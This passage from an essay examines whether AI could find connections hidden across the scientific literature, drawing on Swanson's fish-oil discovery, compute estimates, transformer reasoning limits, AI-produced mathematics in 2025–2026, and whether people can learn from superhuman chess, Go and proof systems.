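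*Toward discovery support systems* (1996) describes how Gordon and Lindsay later reproduced the fish-oil discovery with computer-based searching. This shows that the connection didn't depend on a lucky guess by Swanson, although they already knew what they were looking for.

Swanson and Smalheiser also explained why such connections go unnoticed. When a scientific field grows too large for its members to follow, it splits into specialities. As science grows, so does the number of specialities, and the number of possible connections between them grows much faster than the number of papers. A single system that had read everything would not have to specialise for this reason, but it would still have to search a very large number of possible connections.

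### The cost of trying every combination

A hundred million papers make about 5 × 10¹⁵ pairs. Suppose a language model that performs 10¹¹ operations per token spends 1,000 tokens on each pair, enough to read two abstracts and write a few sentences about them. Each pair would take 10¹⁴ operations, and all the pairs together would take about 5 × 10²⁹. In September 2025, Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks the computing power used in AI, estimated that the largest training run so far had used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly a thousandth of that total.

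| What the model compares | Combinations | Operations | Number of such training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paper with every other | 10⁸ | 10²² | 1/50,000 |
| Every pair | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10²⁹ | 1,000 |
| Every set of three | 1.7 × 10²³ | 1.7 × 10³⁷ | over 30 billion |

The first row is feasible now, since a thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would finish it in under three hours. The second row is not yet feasible, but a thousandfold increase in computing power would reduce it to the size of one large training run. Even with that increase, the sets of three would take over 30 million such runs, so any system that combines more than two things at a time has to choose which combinations to examine.

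A system needs much less computation if it compares only papers that share a technical term. If each paper contains 20 such terms and each term appears in 1,000 papers, the system has to compare each paper with at most 20,000 others instead of 100 million. This would take about 10²⁶ operations, a fifth of the training run in Epoch's estimate. Swanson and Smalheiser's program ARROWSMITH worked on the same principle. It took the titles of articles on two subjects and listed the words that appeared in both sets, leaving out about 5,000 words too common to be useful. A person then decided which of the listed words might point to a real connection.

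The index saves work, but it will miss a connection when two fields describe the same thing in different words. Today's systems can partly get around this by turning each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. But an article on fish oil and one on Raynaud's disease share only one detail about the blood, and a system that looks for papers on similar subjects could easily miss it.

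Human knowledge also includes much more than published papers, so the table probably understates the problem. But a good researcher never considers most of these pairs, and doesn't seem to miss much by ignoring possible links between subjects as distant as medieval coinage and newt mating.

### What fits into a single flash

Even if a system had all the right facts in view, the number of steps it can take in a "flash" limits what it can do with them. Most language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers, often around a hundred. For each token, every layer combines information from the tokens before it and does a small calculation. One pass through the stack produces one new token. A longer text adds calculations the model can do in parallel, but the number of layers stays the same, so the model can't do any more of them in sequence in one pass.

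In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal (2023) proved that a certain kind of shallow circuit can compute anything a transformer computes in one pass, given some limits on how precisely the transformer stores its numbers. These circuits are made of simple components that check whether enough of their inputs are "on". The number of components can grow with the input, but the number a signal passes through from one end to the other stays fixed.

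Shallow circuits can add, multiply and sort, but most complexity theorists believe, without proof, that they can't do some simple tasks once the input is long enough. One such task is to work out where each of five cups ends up after many shuffles. A person can do this easily by writing down the new order after each shuffle.

A language model can do the same thing if it writes out its reasoning, because it reads each token back in before producing the next. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that the gain depends heavily on how many steps the model writes. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to the length, a slightly adapted transformer can follow the cups through any number of shuffles. If it can grow polynomially with the length, the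 model can solve exactly the problems in P, the class complexity theorists usually treat as feasible.

So the limit applies only to what the system perceives in a flash. People seem to have a similar limit. At 200 firings a second, a chain of neurons can fire only about a hundred times in sequence during a half-second glance. The brain must therefore work out whatever we perceive in that time in very few steps, using a huge number of neurons in parallel.

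How much this matters for combining knowledge depends on how long the chains are. Swanson's chain from fish oil to blood to Raynaud's disease has two links. Even long chains need few rounds if a system works on all of them at once. In the first round, it joins every pair of links that meet, which gives chains of two. In the second, it joins those into chains of four. After ten rounds, it has chains of up to 1,024 links. Merrill and Sabharwal used this idea in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) to show that a transformer whose number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the input length can determine whether two points in a network are connected. The number of combinations is a much bigger obstacle to finding connections than the number of rounds, because in each round the system has to consider every possible meeting point for every pair of points.

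Yuxi Liu and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that some other kinds of thinking need many steps that depend on one another, so extra processors working in parallel can't replace those steps. Examples include long mathematical arguments and predicting how a large number of moving objects will affect each other. The argument relies partly on the same unproven beliefs about shallow circuits, but it fits experience. To predict where the balls on a billiard table will be after the tenth collision, one generally has to work out the ninth first.

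Yudkowsky asked for a very large amount of computing power without distinguishing more processors from more sequential steps. If Liu and colleagues are right, no number of processors would let a mind instantly perceive the answer to a truly serial problem unless it had already worked out and stored the answer. A chess master does roughly this when learning to recognise positions. Storing answers works for problems that come up often, but a mind can't prepare for every question that human knowledge might raise.

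### Combining two facts without writing anything down

Researchers have tested whether language models can combine stored facts in one pass, without writing out the intermediate steps. They call this latent multi-hop reasoning. For example, answering "What element has the atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died?" requires knowing that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon.

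Tests of whether a model can combine two facts can mislead, because the model may have seen the combined fact in its training text. Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans (2025), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this by training models on invented facts. For example, one document might say that Ann is married to Bob, and another that Bob was born in Lima. When the models had to say immediately where Ann's spouse was born, they did no better than chance. They could answer when allowed to write out the steps, so they had learned both facts. They could sometimes answer immediately if one of the facts was real and came from their original training.

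The last result shows that the failure isn't a general inability. Balesni and colleagues warned that artificial experiments can make models look worse than they are. Real facts appear in many different contexts in a model's training data, while invented ones appear only in a few similar sentences.

In *Hopping Too Late*, Eden Biran and colleagues (2024) proposed an explanation for why models sometimes fail to combine two facts. A model usually works out the first fact (Tesla's age, say) in its earlier layers and looks up the second in later ones. If it works out the first too late, it has already passed the layers that could have used it to look up the second. They tested this by copying the model's internal state from a later layer back into an earlier one and letting the model continue from there. At least one such copy produced the right answer for up to 66% of the questions the model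 had got wrong.

Models have become better at answering multi-step questions without writing anything down. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, reported in January 2026 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered about 60% of his two-step questions and about a third of his three-step ones this way. The much older GPT-4 answered about 10% of the two-step questions. On four-step questions, every model he tested scored close to chance. These results don't include the strongest models of late 2026, but the trend suggests that models can do more reasoning without written steps than they used to. This is still far from combining everything a model knows at once, and a model that can write out its steps has little need to do that.

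Even when a model combines two facts, it usually doesn't keep the result, whereas a person who makes such a connection may remember it for life. In a reply to kavya in *kavya's shortform*, the forum user J Bostock pointed out that a model which has learned "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" separately must have both active at once to reach "A leads to C", and must work it out again the next time.

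### Patel's question and Gwern's answer

Dwarkesh Patel, who had questioned Deutsch about universal explainers, also asked why language models that had memorised nearly all human knowledge hadn't made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery" (Marginal Revolution, *Dwarkesh's Question*, 2025). He thought a moderately intelligent person who remembered that much medicine would notice when two facts about symptoms pointed to a cure. In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen had joked that the models probably had made such connections and nobody had asked them. By February 2025 Cowen was less sure, and Patel said nobody had given him a good answer.

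Swanson's work suggests that Cowen's joke was partly right. Someone has to choose a disease, collect the two sets of papers and ask about them together, which chatbot users rarely do. The experiments on combining facts suggest a second reason, that a model doesn't necessarily connect what it learned from separate documents.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern offered a more ambitious explanation in *LLM Daydreaming* (2025). He pointed out that a language model stops learning once its training ends, much like a person with amnesia who can't form new memories, and he knew of no such person who had produced a major new idea. A model also does nothing between questions, while people go on thinking in the background and may get an idea in the shower about a problem they gave up on years ago.

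Gwern suggested giving models something similar, a "day-dreaming loop" with four steps:

1. Pick two items at random from the model's store of knowledge.
2. Ask a model to look for a connection between them that isn't obvious.
3. Ask a second model, the critic, to judge whether the connection is new, coherent and useful.
4. Add the good ones to the store, so that later rounds can build on them.

The loop depends on good ideas being easier to recognise than to produce, just as it is easier to laugh at a pun than to think of one. Gwern also thought the loop might never need to pick three items at once. If any two of the three make an interesting combination, the model stores it and can later join it to the third. This would avoid the 10³⁷ operations needed for sets of three, but it fails when no two of the items are interesting without the third. Gwern thought such cases might be too rare to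 worry about. He may be right, although it's hard to know how many discoveries of that kind people have missed.

He expected most of the computing power to go to useless combinations, and called this the "daydreaming tax". Based on human brains, he guessed that it might make a model up to 20 times as expensive to run. Few customers would pay that for an occasional insight, so he thought companies might run expensive daydreaming models in private and use the results to train cheaper ones.

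The figure of 20 looks optimistic for random pairs of papers. Suppose that a million of the 5 × 10¹⁵ pairs contain a discovery. A random search would find one in about every five billion attempts, using 5 × 10²³ operations, about a thousandth of the training run in Epoch's estimate. That might still be worthwhile for a cure. But even if the critic wrongly approved only one useless pair in a million, it would approve about 5,000 useless pairs for every real discovery, and somebody would have to test them all. Testing each one on 32 patients, as the doctors in Albany did with fish oil, would take 160,000 patients per discovery.

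Human daydreams probably avoid much of this because they aren't random. People mostly connect things they already care about or things that resemble each other. Gwern recognised that restricting the pairs would save money but worried that the most distant connections might be the most valuable.

The software engineer Sean Goedecke, who discussed Gwern's loop, thought that models mainly lacked "scaffolding", the software that supplies a model with useful data and acts on its answers. The two explanations are compatible because the loop is a kind of scaffolding and needs no new type of model.

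### What models have found since

Later events in mathematics have partly answered Patel. The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, and Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, runs a website that records which ones are still open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom called this a misrepresentation. His site listed a problem as open if he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions that mathematicians had already published. Weil deleted the post.

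The episode embarrassed OpenAI, but it demonstrated undiscovered public knowledge well. One of the problems had been solved about 20 years earlier, and the person who kept the list didn't know. To find that out, GPT-5 had to recognise that a theorem in one paper answered a question asked elsewhere, perhaps in different words, which is hard to do with a keyword search. It didn't have to combine knowledge from different sources.

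In January 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao described a more impressive case, in which AI solved Erdős problem 728 "more or less autonomously". He wrote that nobody had found the same result in the literature, only similar results with similar proofs. It's hard to say how much of such a proof is recombination, but human mathematicians also mostly adapt methods they have read about. Since then models have produced much more, including the Navier-Stokes proof and the hundreds of manuscripts OpenAI published in October 2026, so Patel's complaint no longer applies to mathematics.

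Mathematics is also the field where a critic works best. A program can check a proof written in a formal language, so a model can make thousands of bad attempts and the program will reject them. Patel asked about medicine, where nobody can tell whether a cure works just by reading it.

Anthropic's claim that its Claude model helped discover a novel enzyme system led to a dispute over credit. Reuters reported the claim in September 2026 in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. The New York Times then asked in a headline, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* A research group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, the group may have supplied much of what Claude seemed to discover, though it would still be unclear what Claude added.

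Swanson and Smalheiser faced a simpler version of this question. They acknowledged that someone might already have thought of a connection privately, and claimed only that nobody had published it. Checking the published literature is less useful for a model whose users show it their unpublished results. To establish that a model found something by itself, its developer would need a record of everything the model had access to.

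### What no amount of reading can supply

Max More argued in 1998 that a superintelligence would not only have to wait for experiments but would also need money and the cooperation of people and companies, and would mostly have to work at their pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work.

Kevin Kelly developed the point about experiments in his essay for The Technium, where he uses "thinkism" for the mistaken belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. In his view, no intelligence could work out how the human body functions by reading all the scientific literature and thinking about it. Biological experiments take days, months or years because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles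 without a collider.

Kelly doesn't think simulation solves the problem, because a simulation runs faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, and someone has to check against reality that the missing parts don't matter. This is true, but the missing parts often matter little. Astronomers need only seconds to predict an eclipse centuries ahead, because almost nothing about the Moon except its mass and motion affects the answer. Cells are harder to simulate because a small chemical detail can change the outcome. Kelly accepts that scientists can use simulations to pick out the most promising experiments, and that AI will make science considerably faster.

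How much faster depends partly on how much people have overlooked in the data they already have, and there is good evidence that they have overlooked a lot. In 1982 physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. The proof is short and uses only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s, so they could have proved it about half a century earlier.

AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, is a larger example. It learned to predict the shapes of proteins from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured, and by 2022 it had predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins. Measuring a single structure can take months or years. No person had been able to extract that much from the existing structures, so a shortage of intelligence was part of what held the field back. But the program could learn the patterns only because researchers had spent decades measuring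 proteins.

Kelly is therefore right that reading can't replace experiments, though he may underestimate how many questions existing results could already answer. Those results can't settle Swanson's fish-oil hypothesis, however. The 2009 review of Raynaud's treatments called for better-designed trials, and a system that had read every paper on fish oil would still need those trials.

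## Whether people can follow what a stronger system discovers

Swanson was the first to publish the connection between fish oil and Raynaud's disease, but a doctor can follow it in a paragraph. Sullivan expected that people could likewise understand anything a stronger mind discovers, even if they might never have invented it themselves. There is now some evidence about how well people can follow stronger systems, because programs beat every person at chess and Go and have begun to prove theorems that mathematicians couldn't.

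### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to chess champions

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself. It never saw a human game, but according to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, its neural network came to represent many of the concepts human players use. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that human players don't use and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. The journal PNAS published the later version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). The method has four steps:

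1. Take the sequence of moves that AlphaZero prefers in some position, and compare it with sequences that it considered and rejected. Find a set of weights, one for each neuron in a layer of the network, that gives the preferred sequence a higher weighted total at every step. These weights represent the concept.
2. Find other positions that fit the same weights, and use them to train another AI system that doesn't know the concept. Discard the concept if the training doesn't help that system play such positions.
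3. Discard the concept unless it contains information that is present in AlphaZero's games and missing from human ones.
4. Show the remaining positions to the grandmasters.

As a simple example of the first step, suppose three neurons have activities of 5, 2 and 7 in the preferred sequence and 5, 6 and 3 in the rejected one. A weight of 1 on the third neuron and 0 on the others is enough to separate the two. The real calculation uses many more neurons and sequences, and minimises the total weight needed to separate the sequences, which favours concepts that depend on only a few neurons.

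In one position, White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened Black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen to regroup on the other side of the board. This relieves the pressure on the king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but say it is difficult to label without oversimplifying. The grandmasters therefore had to learn it from examples.

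All four were current or former world champions. They first tried to solve positions by themselves, then studied AlphaZero's moves, and finally tried further positions that used the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often in the final positions than in the first ones, and their comments suggested that they understood the plans behind them.

A sample of four players can show that this kind of teaching is possible, but not how often it would work. Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary and don't claim more than this. If the lesson had no effect, and each player was equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would improve one time in 16. They might also have improved because they had warmed up or had learned to expect surprising answers. A second group that studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions would have helped rule out these explanations.

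The result supports Sullivan, since people seem to have learned ideas from a stronger system that they hadn't developed themselves. But the second step discards any concept that another AI system can't learn from examples, so the study was designed to find teachable concepts and provides little evidence about whether unteachable ones exist. The concepts it found also mostly combine familiar chess ideas in ways that break traditional rules of good play, and philosophers who believe in cognitive closure never denied that people could learn new combinations of familiar ideas.

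### Go players before and after AlphaGo

In 2016 another DeepMind program, AlphaGo, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. In the second game it played the now famous "move 37", which it estimated a human would choose only one time in 10,000. Comparably strong programs became available to the public the following year, so researchers could study what thousands of players learned from them.

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues studied more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to compare each player's chances of winning after the actual move with the chances after the program's choice. Players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that nobody had played before, and these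 novel moves became associated with better decisions.

*Computers and chess masters* describes two related studies. In one, the quality of players' decisions barely changed until a free program came out in early 2017. It then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at about two points in less than two years, with younger players improving much more than older ones. In the other study, Korean players doing military service without access to the new programs didn't improve significantly, while their peers with access did. This is good evidence that the programs caused the improvement.

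It's harder to tell how much the players understood. A professional could memorise a program's recommended move without knowing why it works, and the move would presumably still count as novel if no person had played it before. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that human moves have matched a program's choices much more often since 2017, and suggests that people may be copying those choices.

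Go players copied authorities long before they had computers to copy. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) describes an opening move that was popular around 1990 and had a respectable record. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the century, called it poor, and professionals stopped playing it. Some may have understood his reasons, but they could drop the move without understanding them.

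Beheim calculates that there are about 94 quadrillion possible games within the first seven moves. Most are silly, but even a player who has memorised many moves soon reaches a position they have never studied. If they still play better there, they have learned something more general than a list of moves. Beheim also examined 118,348 human games from 1600 to 2024 and found that AI had caused only a "modest, short-lived disruption" in openings, which he takes as a sign that people and programs were converging on similar play. Much of his analysis concerns the first moves, so it could miss changes later in the game.

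The Go studies support the claim that people can learn part of what a stronger system knows, which is weaker than Sullivan's claim. The levelling-off after two years suggests a limit, though not necessarily one on understanding. A player might fully understand a strong move when a program shows it, yet still be unable to find the next one in a timed game.

### Checking a proof and grasping it

A proof allows a stricter test because every step is on the page. But checking every step is different from grasping the proof. For example, the first n odd numbers add up to n², so 1 + 3 + 5 = 3². To prove this, note that it is true for n = 1, and suppose it is true for some n. The next odd number is 2n + 1, and adding it to n² gives (n + 1)², so it is also true for n + 1. A reader can agree with each step and still feel that the result is a coincidence.

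A square of coins with n rows of n becomes the next larger square when 2n + 1 coins are added along two sides. Someone who sees this knows why the odd numbers appear, and can use the same reasoning to work out how many blocks it takes to enlarge a cube. Applying an idea to a new problem is a reasonable test of whether someone has understood it.

The proof of the four-colour theorem was the first famous proof that no person could check in full. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced it in 1976. They supposed that some map needs five colours and considered the smallest one. It can't contain a country with only three neighbours, because if we remove that country, the smaller map needs only four colours. The three neighbours use at most three of them, which leaves one for the missing country. Appel and Haken found more than 1,800 arrangements of countries that can be ruled out by more complicated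 arguments of this kind, and showed that the smallest five-colour map would have to contain at least one of them, so no such map exists. A computer needed more than a thousand hours to rule out the arrangements.

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting this proof changes what "proof" means. He held that mathematicians expect a proof to be surveyable, meaning that a person can go through all of it and see that it works. Nobody had done that with the computer's part, so he thought belief in the theorem rested partly on something like a laboratory experiment.

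Tymoczko illustrated the point with a story about Martian mathematicians and a genius called Simon. Simon gives ordinary proofs at first, but later says that some proofs are too long to include and that he has checked them himself. The others can reconstruct only some of his results, but they trust him so much that they accept the rest because "Simon says". Tymoczko thought that relying on a computer had the same logical form, although people have better reasons to trust computers.

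Paul Teller replied the following year that people need surveyability to check a proof, but that it isn't part of what makes something a proof. If he is right, the four-colour argument was a proof whether or not anyone could survey it. This is a good reply about what "proof" means, but on his view a valid proof can still be too long for people to take in.

In 1997 a new proof of the theorem reduced the number of arrangements to 633, though it still needed a computer. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version in which a proof-checking program verified every step. His version gave people a better reason to believe the theorem, but didn't make the hundreds of cases any easier to take in.

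### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Mathematicians now face something like Simon on a large scale. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unnamed model that the public can't use. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they fall into 372 families of related results, which came from about 4,000 problems. Most results used about three hours of computing on average, measured in ChatGPT Pro thinking time.

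Many come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Mathematicians then don't have to trust OpenAI's reasoning, but they still have to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper. If someone meant to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes but left out the requirement that the two numbers be prime, Lean would accept a trivial proof.

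In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. That is much lower than in August, when OpenAI published solutions to ten old problems and, according to Quartz (2026), a complete Lean proof of each.

Errors were soon found in the October release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) adds that OpenAI revised 14 more. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

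At first, little apart from the Lean proofs had been independently confirmed. The manuscripts include a claimed proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* noted that mathematicians hadn't confirmed the famous results and that the advisory group OpenAI consulted hadn't endorsed them.

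Mathematicians have given mixed reports on understanding the papers. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the ones he looked at cited other people's work better.

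This gives the critics of universality some support, but bad writing could explain much of it. Infobae reports that OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data rather than polished papers. Experts also found the error behind the three withdrawals within a day, so they could follow at least part of that argument.

The Navier-Stokes proof shows that a computer can check a proof that mathematicians don't yet understand. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* says the model took about 88 hours to find its solution, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, mathematicians have been trying to follow it since OpenAI released it on 8 September. Four weeks after the release, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge published a study showing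 that the Lean proof doesn't match the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean proof probably does solve the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, mathematicians who study the paper are working through a different argument from the one the computer checked.

On 26 October OpenAI also announced that its model had proved the existence part of the Yang-Mills problem, which asks whether a central theory of physics is mathematically sound. The proof is 1,147 pages long. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI was withholding it while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it, and that the committee wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it. Until it is released, everyone else has to take OpenAI's word for the result.

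There are also signs that people can build on such results. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the model's disproof of an Erdős conjecture, released in May, has already inspired further work. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, and mathematicians can use a theorem without understanding its proof. But if they have adapted the disproof's method to new problems, they have passed the test that the coins illustrate.

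### What insects can predict

People might be able to predict some of what a superintelligence does without understanding its reasoning. In a 1998 discussion with colleagues, Hal Finney examined the popular comparison between people facing superhuman minds and insects facing people. He pointed out that insects probably don't understand anything, so it isn't informative that they don't understand us. But their instincts amount to a model of the world, and we can ask whether that model predicts people correctly at the level of detail it covers.

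He thought it did so reasonably well, and the butterflies that avoid people were only one of his examples. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have thrived alongside people, often to our detriment, without knowing what a person is.

People already predict chess programs in a similarly limited way. A beginner can't guess a strong program's next move but can be almost certain that it will win, which is the more useful prediction for many purposes.

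An insect's model covers only some of the human behaviour that affects it, which weakens the argument. A butterfly can avoid a net, but it cannot anticipate a farmer's decision to plough up its meadow, which matters to it far more. Insects also acquired their instincts through evolution, in which enormous numbers of them died, and people might not get that many attempts. Finney's point shows that understanding can be partial, but the part we understand might not include what we most need to know.

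### Why games and proofs may be easy cases

Chess and Go players can quickly find out whether they have learned anything by checking whether they win more often. In mathematics, the proof checker Lean can reject a bad proof. If a superintelligence proposed a new economic policy or a theory of ageing, people might have to wait decades to discover that they had misunderstood it.

People also invented the rules of these games and the basic definitions of mathematics. A chess concept is ultimately about which moves to make, and anyone can see the moves. A Lean proof can introduce strange new objects, but it has to define each one in terms people have already accepted. If there are ideas that nobody could express in this way, they would never appear among the 722 manuscripts.

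People have presumably posed most of the questions so far, but that may be changing. Several mathematicians told Scientific American they suspected that OpenAI's model had come up with some of the questions in the company's manuscripts, because those questions were very specific or contradicted what experts believed. Infobae says OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's question about this. The mathematicians could understand those questions, but a system that chooses its own might eventually pose some that people can't understand.

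In another respect, these tests were unusually hard on people. AlphaZero could not explain itself, so the grandmasters had only its moves to learn from. Mathematicians received hundreds of manuscripts at once, many badly written. A fairer test of Sullivan's claim would use a system that is good at teaching and give its students years to ask questions and work through exercises. Deutsch would expect the students to succeed eventually, but McGinn would expect that they would never understand some ideas, however good the teacher was.
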